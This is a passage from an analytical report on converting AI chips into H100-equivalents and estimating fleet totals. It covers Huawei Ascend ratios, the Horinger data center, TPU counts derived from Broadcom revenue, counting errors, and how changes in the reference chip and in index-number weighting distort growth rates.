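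Cunningham cites utilization of about 30% for Huawei's training of a Pangu Ultra model, which it had adapted to the hardware, on roughly 6,000 Ascend processors. According to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Ascend chips have fast arithmetic relative to their memory and links, so the team used simulations to find a model shape that would keep the chips busy. System-level tuning also helped. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a 35% relative gain in utilization for a smaller model. A developer with less engineering support, or with a model designed for Nvidia's GPUs, would probably get less than 30%.

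The 30% is not unusually low. In the test mentioned earlier, Nvidia's GB300s reached 33% of their 8-bit peak on DeepSeek-V3, which is close to Pangu Ultra MoE in size. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a steady rate of 21% for pretraining on Nvidia's B300, measured against the chip's 16-bit peak, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

Utilization percentages from different reports are only roughly comparable because developers count operations differently. The Beam report leaves out the core of the attention calculation, which was about 2% of its total operations. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which describes training software written by AI, includes it, and on the smallest Ascend model it was 26.5% of the total. Leaving it out for that model would lower a utilization of 40% to 29%.

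A rough calculation shows that, for a team as capable as Huawei's, the 910C's lack of FP8 slows training far more than weak software does. If the 910C trains at 30% of its 16-bit peak, it performs 226 trillion operations per second. Each GB300 in Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 test performed 1,648 trillion, as much as 7.3 910Cs. The ratio of the two chips' peak 8-bit speeds is only 3.3. The lack of FP8 doubles that ratio, and the 910C's lower utilization adds just 10%.

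Cunningham's model gives a somewhat larger gap, eight to ten 910Cs per GB300, after allowing for failures and recovery time. These losses are uncertain. Meituan says its LongCat run finished without returning to an earlier saved copy of the model, but it has not published the run's duration, utilization or failure rate. Cunningham assumes that the cluster made progress for 40% to 75% of the elapsed time, a range that alone changes the effective speed by almost a factor of two.

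Other reports show that Ascend chips can run large jobs, but not how fast. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, relays a Shenzhen government statement that 1,000 910Cs handled post-training, which refines an already trained model, and that the team adjusted all of the model's parameters. Calculating a conversion ratio would also require the time taken and a comparable run on Nvidia's chips.

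### DeepSeek's four-to-one estimate and the Ascend 950DT

A transcript of a private meeting between investors and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, leaked in July 2026. According to Cunningham, Liang said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators and that they were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series GPUs. If each B-series GPU counts as 2.53 H100e, each Huawei accelerator counts as 0.63 H100e. That is below the 910C's 0.76, but Liang referred to the newer Ascend 950 series, so the two ratios may describe different chips.

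Cunningham compares one of these newer chips, the 950DT, with the GB300 on several measures. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia, and the table shows the size of that fleet in GB300-equivalents on each measure.

| Measure | 950DTs per GB300 | 160,000 950DTs in GB300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 | 80,000 |
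| Inference, modeled | 2.9–3.3 | 48,000–55,000 |
| Liang's estimate | 4 | 40,000 |
| Peak arithmetic speed | about 5 | 32,000 |
| Training of frontier models, modeled | 8–10 | 16,000–20,000 |

The fleet's value varies by a factor of five. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them, so the second row is the most relevant. Measuring by peak speed would undervalue the fleet by about a third. A government worried about China's ability to train frontier models would have more reason to use the last row. Both these rows come from Cunningham's calculations, though, and could change once outsiders test the chip.

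### Huawei's Horinger data center

Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how much uncertainty remains even when the chip's ratio is fairly well known. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, summarize the method, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives details for each building:

1. Satellite images show the type, size and number of cooling units on four buildings. Their combined cooling capacity implies 286 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI left out the campus's North zone, where the roofs have too few cooling towers for AI servers.
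2. Water vapor and traces of moving fan blades in the images suggest that three of the buildings are running.
3. Multiplying capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area, brings the three buildings to 170 megawatts.
4. Huawei's estimated sales four months before each building opened suggest which chips went into it. The result is about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.
5. At 0.76 H100e for each 910C, and less for each 910B, the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

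Using 0.81 for the 910C would add only about 5,000 H100e, while the top of the interval is almost four times the bottom, so the uncertainty comes mostly from the earlier steps. One check on those steps is power per chip. Horinger's 170 megawatts is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the equipment, and Cunningham's 23 megawatts for 16,000 chips in CloudMatrix systems is 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100e on 221 megawatts for another site with 910Cs, which is 17% more compute per megawatt than at Horinger.

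Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data center in the world. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have about 12%, so it is far smaller whichever ratio the analyst chooses for the 910C.

The ratio matters more for the campus's next building, which Epoch AI expects to open in early 2028. It assumes the building will have 76,000 950DTs, which would add 37,000 H100e, or about 0.49 each. That is a third less per chip than the older 910C, whose rating reflects its fast INT8 arithmetic. The building would also add only about 270 H100e per megawatt, compared with 480 for the buildings already running. But Cunningham estimates that a 910C uses about three times as much energy per generated token as a 950DT, so Huawei's new building would probably be the most efficient on the campus for running models.

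## From chip counts to a fleet total

At Horinger, the number of chips was more uncertain than the value of each one. The same is true of most US-designed chips. Google publishes the speed of each TPU but not how many it buys, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue of Google's supplier, Broadcom.

### From Broadcom's revenue to TPUs

The calculation for 2025 has six steps:

1. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 fiscal year.
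2. Custom AI chips made up about 65% of that, or $13 billion. The rest came from networking products.
3. Google accounted for about 90% of the custom-chip revenue, or roughly $12 billion.
4. For each TPU generation, Epoch AI estimates what a chip costs Broadcom to make and adds Broadcom's profit to get the price Google pays.
5. It splits Google's spending among the generations in production each quarter, then divides each part by that chip's price to get a number of chips.
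6. It multiplies each number by the chip's conversion ratio and adds up the results.

Broadcom doesn't disclose how much of its custom-chip revenue comes from Google. For 2024, Epoch AI estimated the amount by subtracting the spending of Meta, the other main customer. Because Broadcom's chief executive sits on its board, Meta reported its spending with Broadcom, which was about $987 million. Subtracting that from custom-chip revenue of $8 billion to $8.5 billion leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, Epoch AI compares several rougher estimates. Google's capital spending rose by about 75%, which would imply $12 billion to $13 billion for TPUs if TPU spending grew at the same rate. Other analysts' estimates run from $11 billion to $13 billion.

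The production cost in step 4 covers the silicon that does the arithmetic, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and smaller items such as the circuit board and testing. The price is then

price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's margin)

A TPU v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's margin at 50% to 65%, so Google would pay $3,500 to $5,000 for a chip that costs $1,750 to make.

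The table applies the last two steps to the final quarter of 2024, using the data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

| Chip | Google's spending (millions) | Price per chip | Chips | Conversion ratio | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | $814 | $2,704 | 301,000 | 0.20 | 60,000 |
| TPU v5p | $809 | $6,022 | 134,000 | 0.46 | 62,000 |
| TPU v6e | $704 | $4,059 | 173,000 | 0.93 | 161,000 |
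| Total | $2,327 | | 609,000 | | 283,000 |

The v6e accounted for 30% of the spending but 57% of the capacity. A dollar spent on it bought about three times as many H100e as a dollar spent on either of the other chips.

### The most uncertain input

The estimated number of chips depends most on Broadcom's margin. Raising the assumed margin from 50% to 65% increases every price by 43% and cuts every count by 30%. Varying the custom-chip share between 65% and 70% changes the count by less than 20%, as does varying Google's spending across the range of estimates. UBS estimated the margin at 55%, and in early 2026 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, rejected a suggestion that it was only 45% to 50%.

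For H100e, the mix of generations probably matters more, and there is less evidence about it. Google and Broadcom say little about the mix, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. In January 2026, feedback from these experts led Epoch AI to assume that Google switches faster from one generation to the next. Epoch AI's estimate of TPU capacity rose by 36%, while its estimates of the number of chips and their total cost rose by 5% and 3%. The revision also slightly lowered Broadcom's assumed margin, but that adds chips without making them faster. The 29% rise in capacity per chip must therefore have come from the mix.

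The mix has so much influence because the same money can buy very different amounts of capacity. If Google had spent the whole $2.33 billion in late 2024 on v5es, it would have received 861,000 chips, worth 171,000 H100e. If it had spent it all on v6es, it would have received a third fewer chips (573,000) but about three times the capacity (532,000 H100e).

Chip numbers and capacity also grew at different rates in 2026. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100e, so the average TPU rose from about 2.1 H100e to 2.5. A TPU v7 counts as 2.33, so the second quarter probably included some weaker chips and the third some stronger ones. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments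 of the TPU 8i, which has a provisional ratio of about 2.6, during the third quarter. Rounding in the published figures could also explain part of the difference.

The revenue method gives a similar answer for that quarter. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports AI semiconductor revenue of $16.7 billion. If custom chips still made up 65% to 70% of that revenue, and Google's share of those chips was the 78% that the bank HSBC forecast for 2026, Google would have spent $8.5 to $9.1 billion. At $12,000 each, that would buy 710,000 to 760,000 v7s, equal to 1.6 to 1.8 million H100e. This is within 20% of the published estimate, even though the shares and the price come from older evidence.

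### Intervals around the total

Epoch AI uses the same kind of Monte Carlo simulation as for Huawei to turn the ranges for these inputs into a range for the total. The 90% interval covers the middle 90% of the simulated totals.

Most of Epoch AI's intervals span about a factor of two, but their width depends on the evidence. For the last quarter of 2024, the interval for the TPU v5e runs from 184,000 to 443,000 chips, a factor of 2.4. The interval for the H100 and H200 together runs from 580,000 to 797,000, a factor of 1.4, because Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing directly. The intervals for Huawei's chips are less reliable, since Epoch AI has no revenue model for the company and calls its ranges for chip numbers "relatively unprincipled".

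Adding up the intervals for a fleet's chips gives too wide a range for the fleet, unless the chip estimates are all too low or all too high together. For the three TPUs in the table above, adding the low ends gives 186,000 H100e and adding the high ends gives 401,000. If their errors were independent, the range would be roughly 222,000 to 357,000.

A wrong margin shifts all three TPU counts in the same direction, but a wrong mix raises some and lowers others, because Google can't spend the same dollar on both a v5e and a v6e. The simulation handles both errors correctly if it adds up the chips within each draw and takes the interval from those sums.

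### What counts as one chip

Company disclosures can replace some of these estimates, but only if the analyst knows what the company counted. For example, Jensen Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025 was the number of dies in 3 million packages. A note on his slide gave two GPUs per chip, so by his count a rack that Nvidia sells as having 72 GPUs has 144.

Nvidia's revenue was too low for it to have sold 6 million packages. At $33,000 each, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for the GB200, they would have cost $198 billion. Nvidia's revenue from all AI computing products was $111 billion from February to October 2025, and Blackwell had brought in only about $11 billion in the quarter before that.

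Even with the right definition, Huang's disclosure and the revenue method don't quite agree. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million Blackwell packages through October 2025, about 15% fewer than Huang's figure, a gap of 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI suggests that its Blackwell prices may be too high, that Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper standalone versions, or that the model may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. The last explanation fits the model's Hopper count of 4.3 million, which is slightly above the 4 million Huang reported.

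Grouping the H100 with the H200, or the B100 with the B200, can also cause errors when the count comes from revenue. Ten billion dollars would buy 400,000 H100s at $25,000 each but only about 345,000 H200s at $29,000. Mistaking one for the other would put the H100e total off by about 15%, even with the right ratio. With the B100, the errors partly cancel, as they do with the standalone B200.

### Count errors and ratio errors

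An estimated chip count can be far from the truth, as it was for Amazon's Trainium2. Before Amazon published a figure, Epoch AI started from two Project Rainier data centers in Indiana and Mississippi. Project Rainier is Amazon's computing project for Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that the two sites had about 1 million Trainium2s at the end of 2025. To account for chips elsewhere, Epoch AI assumed in one version of the calculation that the sites had 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2s. That gave a total of 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million.

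Epoch AI's first published estimate, in January 2026, was higher, at about 2.5 million. Amazon reported 1.4 million in February, and Epoch AI adopted that figure in March. The fleet's estimated capacity fell by 44%, from 1.65 million H100e to 920,000, with no change to the conversion ratio. The estimate for the two sites may still have been about right. If so, those sites had nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2s, rather than the roughly half implied by a total of 1.9 million.

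The revision is also a reason to be cautious about stated confidence, because an interval reflects only the errors that the analyst allowed for. In a note in its January data, Epoch AI said it was "relatively confident" that Amazon had received more than 2 million Trainium2s.

The table compares this revision with other errors and choices, including several from earlier sections. The last column shows the larger result divided by the smaller one.

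| Error or choice | What it changes | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 16-bit speed, most chips | Ratio | 1.0 |
| B200 or GB200 specifications | Ratio | 1.1 |
| TPP or 8-bit speed, GB300 | Ratio | 1.5 |
| Trainium2 count before or after the revision | Count | 1.8 |
| 8-bit or 16-bit speed, TPU v4 | Ratio | 2.0 |
| Dies or packages, Blackwell | Count | 2.0 |
| Low or high end of a typical 90% interval | Count | about 2 |
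| 8-bit speed or inference index, GB300 against H100 | Ratio | about 10 |

When chips are compared by peak speed, the choice of number format usually affects the fleet total less than the chip count does. Comparing them by inference capacity instead changes the total far more than either, so a precise count helps little if the score doesn't suit the question.

The effect of a count error on the total also depends on the chip's ratio. Epoch AI can't say whether Amazon received 200,000 or 1 million of its older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024. At about 0.2 H100e each, that fivefold range comes to only 40,000 to 200,000 H100e, at most 1% of the world total. A 10% error in the number of GB300s at the end of 2025 would change the total by 380,000 H100e.

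### Delivered, running and retired chips

Epoch AI tries to count chips that suppliers have delivered and that are ready to install, whether or not they are running. Its TPU figures are for chips Broadcom has produced, which may reach Google's data centers later. Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2s had "landed", which could mean delivered or operating.

The delay matters when sales are growing quickly. Chipmakers sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025, about half of the roughly 20 million sold to date. If every chip took three months to come online, at least 2.5 million H100e would have been delivered but idle at the end of the year. An estimate from satellite images of working data centers should therefore be lower than one from sales, even if both are accurate.

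Retired chips have the opposite timing problem, because they stay in the total after they stop working. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them, although it expects AI chips to last only about three to six years. The error is still small. Its data include about 870,000 chips from 2022, worth 283,000 H100e. If all of them had been scrapped by the end of 2025, the world's chip count would be about 4% lower, but its H100e total would be only 1.4% lower. Scrapping all the chips from both 2022 and 2023 would lower the H100e total by about 8%.

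The total also leaves out some chips. Epoch AI believes the designers it doesn't cover account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute, which could still be as much as 2.2 million H100e. The missing chips include Meta's MTIA. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of these, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi, the chips of startups such as Cerebras, and gaming GPUs are also missing. Epoch AI left the new Trainium3 out of its revised Amazon figures because it had too little evidence to estimate how many there were.

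An estimate based on Broadcom's revenue will also miss TPUs from Google's second supplier, MediaTek. Tom's Hardware cites a report that MediaTek initially booked 20,000 wafers of advanced packaging capacity at the chip manufacturer TSMC, and that this could grow to 150,000 by 2027.

Estimating each owner's total requires further assumptions. Epoch AI assigns every TPU through 2025 to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, including those Anthropic rents. It doesn't estimate how many Nvidia chips smugglers have taken into China, so those chips count toward the world total but not toward China's. Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs directly to Anthropic and other customers in 2026, so an analyst can't add all 2 million H100e from the third quarter to Google's fleet.

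## How the unit changes meaning across hardware generations

A series in H100e could mislead over several years even if every chip count were exact. The publisher might switch to a different score or reference chip. Even if the unit's definition stays the same, the hardware behind each H100e changes as buyers move to newer chips.

### From 16-bit to 8-bit speed

*Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) converts each company's Nvidia chips and TPUs to H100e by 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's 2026 sales data use 8-bit speed. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit speed leaves most chips' H100e values unchanged but halves the value of the TPU v4, which runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16. The table lists the TPU v4 and two other chips with the same limitation from Epoch AI's January 2026 data.

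| Chip | Number sold in the data | Ratio at 16 bits (H100e) | Ratio at 8 bits (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 263,000 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| TPU v4i | 30,000 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| AMD MI250X | 45,000 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

Going back to 16-bit speed for these chips would add about 47,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the world total at the end of 2025. The effect on Google's early fleet is much larger. The next table covers the TPUs Google has bought since late 2022, when the data begin.

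| Date | H100e at 8 bits | H100e at 16 bits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2023 | 39,000 | 67,000 | 72% |
| End of 2023 | 207,000 | 245,000 | 19% |
| End of 2024 | 935,000 | 974,000 | 4% |

From March 2023 to the end of 2024, these purchases grew 24-fold by 8-bit speed but 15-fold by 16-bit speed.

The reliable way to join the two series is to recalculate the old totals from the number of chips of each type. The common method of multiplying the old series by the ratio between the two on a single date works badly here because the ratio changes over time. At the end of 2024 it was 0.96, and multiplying the 16-bit figure for March 2023 by 0.96 gives 64,000 H100e instead of the correct 8-bit figure of 39,000. You and Owen took Google's installed TPU capacity from industry analysis, so a reader who has only their total for Google would also need to know how much of it came from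 v4s.

The conversion ratios are not a problem for Nvidia chips, but the older and newer totals still differ. An older Epoch AI series puts the combined 16-bit speed of all working Nvidia chips at 3.9 × 10²¹ operations per second at the end of 2024, or 3.9 million H100e. The newer sales data give 4.7 million for the same date. Unlike the newer data, the older series covers years before 2022, subtracts failed chips and assumes that a chip starts work three months after its sale.

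Allowing for the three-month delay, the two sources nearly agree on Hopper chips, at 3.0 and 3.1 million H100e. But the older series adds about 590,000 H100e of A100-generation chips between early 2022 and mid-2024, while the sales data show 320,000. Both definitions count an A100 as the same fraction of an H100, so the gap comes from the estimated number of chips. The older method inferred the mix of models from known computing clusters, which covered only about a fifth of Nvidia's sales.

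A future switch from 8-bit to 4-bit speed would be far more disruptive. Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to spread widely. The first Blackwell chips, which have 4-bit arithmetic, sold in late 2024, so a similar pace would make 4-bit formats common around 2028. The H100 would still be rated at its 8-bit speed, but the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s in the world at the end of 2025 would go from 8.6 million H100e to 21 million. The world total would rise by about 60% with no chips added.

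### The succession of reference chips

Analysts have used at least three generations of Nvidia chips as references.

| Reference chip | Where it appears | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Description of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 as "80% of A100" | Not stated |
| H100 | Mark Zuckerberg's target for Meta, January 2024 | Not stated |
| H100 | You and Owen, October 2024 | 16-bit speed |
| H100 | Epoch AI's sales data, 2026 | 8-bit speed |
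| GB300 | US authorizations for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Not stated |
| B300 | Institute for Progress, 2025 | 8-bit speed |
| GB300 | Li's inference index, November 2026 | Agentic inference |

If chips are still scored the same way, changing the reference chip only rescales the totals. Measured by 8-bit speed, a GB300-equivalent is 2.53 H100e or 8.0 A100-equivalents, so the world's total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 becomes 7.9 million GB300-equivalents or 63 million A100-equivalents. Countries' shares don't change, so Bogaart and colleagues' estimate of the US share of the world's AI compute since 2022 would still be 72%, and China's share would still be about 10%.

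The score used to compare chips has often changed along with the reference chip, and the unit's name doesn't show this. A million H100s equal 396,000 GB300-equivalents by 8-bit speed, 264,000 by TPP, and about 40,000 by Li's index.

The H100 is becoming less familiar, which is one reason to choose a newer reference chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the H100 had fallen below 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue. H100s also supply little of the compute measured in H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has made about 2 million H200s, which leaves about 2 million H100s in Huang's count of 4 million Hopper GPUs. Those H100s made up a tenth of the world's H100e at the end of 2025.

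How long a discontinued chip can serve as the reference depends on what the unit measures. A unit based on peak speed can keep the chip indefinitely, because the datasheet won't change. A unit based on rental price requires people to keep renting the chip, and one based on benchmarks requires someone to keep testing it with current software. For inference, there is a stronger reason to replace the H100: another chip's performance can't be expressed as a multiple of the H100's at speeds the H100 can't reach.

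### What one H100e contains

An H100e defined by 8-bit speed fixes only the amount of arithmetic. The table adds memory, rated power and estimated price per H100e to the earlier bandwidth comparison. Rated power covers the chip alone, not the rest of the server or cooling.

| Supplied by | Chips needed | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 3.17 | 254 | 6.5 | 1,270 | $38,100 |
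| H100 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.4 | 700 | $25,000 |
| GB200 | 0.40 | 74 | 3.2 | 475 | $14,600 |
| GB300 | 0.40 | 114 | 3.2 | 554 | $17,000 |
| TPU v6e | 1.08 | 34 | 1.8 | 410 | $4,400 |

The TPU's cost is the estimated price Google pays Broadcom.

Memory and power per H100e differ enough between chips to affect planning. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills the memory of 12.5 H100e if the chips are H100s, about 9 if they are GB300s, and 29 if they are TPU v6e chips. A site with 100 megawatts for chips can hold 143,000 H100e if it uses H100s, 181,000 if it uses GB300s, and 244,000 if it uses TPU v6e chips.

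Power per H100e fell with each new Nvidia generation through the GB200, then rose with the GB300. Memory per H100e dropped by more than two-thirds from the A100 to the H100, because arithmetic speed more than tripled while memory stayed at 80 GB. The GB300 reversed only part of that drop.

The mix of chips can also change within a single row of the sales data. Epoch AI estimates that the H200 made up roughly 5% of Hopper shipments in the second quarter of 2024 and 85% in the first quarter of 2025. Between those quarters, the average shipped Hopper chip's memory rose from 83 to 132 GB and its bandwidth from 3.4 to 4.6 terabytes per second.

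Based on the power ratings and prices in the January data, the average H100e across Nvidia's sales and Google's TPU purchases drew 1,120 watts and cost $27,600 in the first quarter of 2023. By the third quarter of 2025, it drew about 500 watts and cost $13,600. An analyst who used the 2023 power figure to convert a new data center's electricity into H100e would get less than half the correct number.

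The same effect makes compute grow faster than electricity use at individual companies. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled its data-center power in both 2024 and 2025, while its compute grew about fourfold each year. Each H100e therefore needed about a quarter less power than the year before.

### Comparing growth rates

Epoch AI has published growth rates for AI compute that range from 2.3 to 4.6 times a year. The rates differ in the score they use, the period they cover, and whether they measure the total stock of chips or the chips sold each quarter.

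| Measure | Stock or sales | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, Nvidia only | Stock | 2019–2024 | 2.3× | 10 |
| 8-bit speed | Quarterly sales | 2022–2025 | 3.3× | 7 |
| 8-bit speed | Quarterly sales | 2024 to mid-2026 | 2.5× | 9 |
| Memory bandwidth | Total shipped since 2022 | 2022–2025 | 4.1× | 6 |
| 8-bit speed | Stock | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6× | 9 |
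| Agentic inference | Stock | Year to mid-2026 | 4.6× | 5 |

Two of these rates have caused particular confusion. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that global computing capacity was doubling every 7 months. In October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) gave a slower rate. Epoch AI calculated both rates from quarterly sales, although the January headline appears to describe the total stock and the October headline only new chips.

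The 7-month and 9-month figures differ because they cover different years. The 7-month figure includes 2023, when, according to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold as H100 sales took off, while the 9-month figure starts in 2024. The slower growth was already present in the January data, in which combined quarterly H100e for Nvidia and Google grew 2.8-fold a year from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026.

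Other series happen to have the same doubling times, though they don't measure the world's supply of AI compute. The record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch AI newsletter gives nine months for the performance of leading AI supercomputers.

Epoch AI reports that AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. This rate isn't comparable to the 3.3-fold growth in quarterly 8-bit sales, because a running total that starts from zero grows very quickly in its first years, whatever it measures. The two rates therefore don't show that bandwidth is growing faster than arithmetic speed.

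The comparison reverses when both measures are running totals. Most of the chips sold in 2022 were A100s, which have about 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth each, and all the chips sold that year had a combined bandwidth of roughly 1.7 million terabytes per second.

| Running total since the start of 2022 | End of 2022 | End of 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (H100e) | 283,000 | about 20 million | 4.1× |
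| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | about 1.7 million | about 70 million | 3.4× |

Measuring from the end of March 2022 raises both growth rates, to about 5.0 for 8-bit arithmetic speed and 4.3 for bandwidth, but arithmetic speed still grows faster. Average bandwidth per H100e fell from about 6 terabytes per second to 3.5 as newer chips came to outnumber A100s.

In its study of inference supply, Epoch AI compares 3.4-fold growth in compute with 4.1-fold growth in bandwidth, and suggests that capacity could grow at close to the 4.1-fold rate as long as bandwidth is the main limit. If the compute figure comes from quarterly sales, as the similar January figure did, the two rates aren't comparable and that estimate is too optimistic. Epoch AI's forecast is less affected because it uses the 3.4-fold rate.

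Li's comparison of inference with 8-bit speed is more reliable because both rates cover the same chips over the same year. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives 1.77, so the average H100e could do 77% more agentic work at the end of the year than at the start. Bandwidth can't explain much of that gain, since a GB300 has slightly less bandwidth per H100e than an H100. The larger memory and 72-chip groups discussed earlier are more likely causes.

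### Index numbers

Adding up unlike things requires weights, and the measured growth of the total depends on which year the weights come from. Economists call this the index-number problem. In a compute series, the weights are the ratios used to convert each chip into the reference chip.

Suppose there are only two types of chip, one old and one new, and analysts score them by how fast they run a typical workload. The new chip's speed advantage is larger on long agent sessions than on short chats. As users move from chats to agent sessions over two years, the new chip counts as more old chips each year.

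| Date | Old chips | New chips | Old chips per new chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |
| After one year | 120 | 40 | 5 |
| After two years | 120 | 100 | 10 |

An analyst can calculate growth from these counts in several ways:

- **Base weights** use the first ratio, 2.5, throughout. The total goes from 125 old-chip equivalents to 370.
- **Current weights** use the latest ratio, 10, throughout. The total goes from 200 to 1,120.
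- **Chain-linking** calculates each year's growth with the ratio from the start of that year, then multiplies the results. First-year growth is 220 / 125, or 1.76. Second-year growth, with a ratio of 5, is 620 / 320, or 1.94. Together they give 3.41.

| Method | Two-year growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 3.0× | 1.7× |
| Chain-linked | 3.4× | 1.8× |
| Current weights | 5.6× | 2.4× |
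| Each date at its own ratio | 9.0× | 3.0× |

The last row shows a mistake readers can easily make. If a publisher updates the ratio each year without revising earlier totals, dividing the newest total, 1,120, by the oldest, 125, gives roughly ninefold growth. Much of that growth comes from giving a higher value to chips that already existed.

Epoch AI's H100e doesn't have this problem because each chip's peak speed is fixed, so base weights, current weights and chain-linking all give the same growth. But fixed speeds also mean the series can't reflect changes in what people use chips for. Base weights have the same limitation with any score. They leave past figures unchanged, which suits a record of purchases or a legal quota, but they value each new chip by how well it runs the base period's workload.

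Current weights suit questions about today's work, such as how much capacity the world has gained for running coding agents. Li's 4.6-fold figure uses current weights, because it applies workloads chosen in 2026 to the chips of mid-2025. Weights based on what customers mostly ran in 2025 would probably give growth between 2.6-fold and 4.6-fold. With current weights, the publisher also has to revise the whole series whenever the workload changes.

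Chain-linking gives the most reasonable long-run growth rate when workloads keep changing. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis adopted it for gross domestic product in 1996, partly because rapidly falling computer prices had distorted growth measured at fixed prices. But a chained compute total no longer equals the sum of the chips. In the example, it is 426 after two years, while the actual chips add up to 370 at the first ratio and 1,120 at the last. A chained series is therefore a poor basis for estimating each company's or country's share of the world's compute.

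To keep a series comparable over time, a publisher needs to state:

- the reference chip, the score, and the exact speed or workload behind it;
- whether the figures are a stock or sales per period, and how they treat undelivered, idle and retired chips;
- which manufacturers and years the data cover;
- which year's conversion ratios apply, and whether a change to them also revises earlier figures.

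When a unit's definition changes, publishing at least a year of figures under both definitions lets readers see how much of the growth is real. Publishing the number of chips of each type is more useful still, because readers can then recalculate the series with a different score for each chip. Epoch AI's sales data give these numbers for most chips but combine the H100 and H200, so readers who want to weight those 4 million chips by memory have to estimate the split themselves or rely on Epoch AI's model of it.
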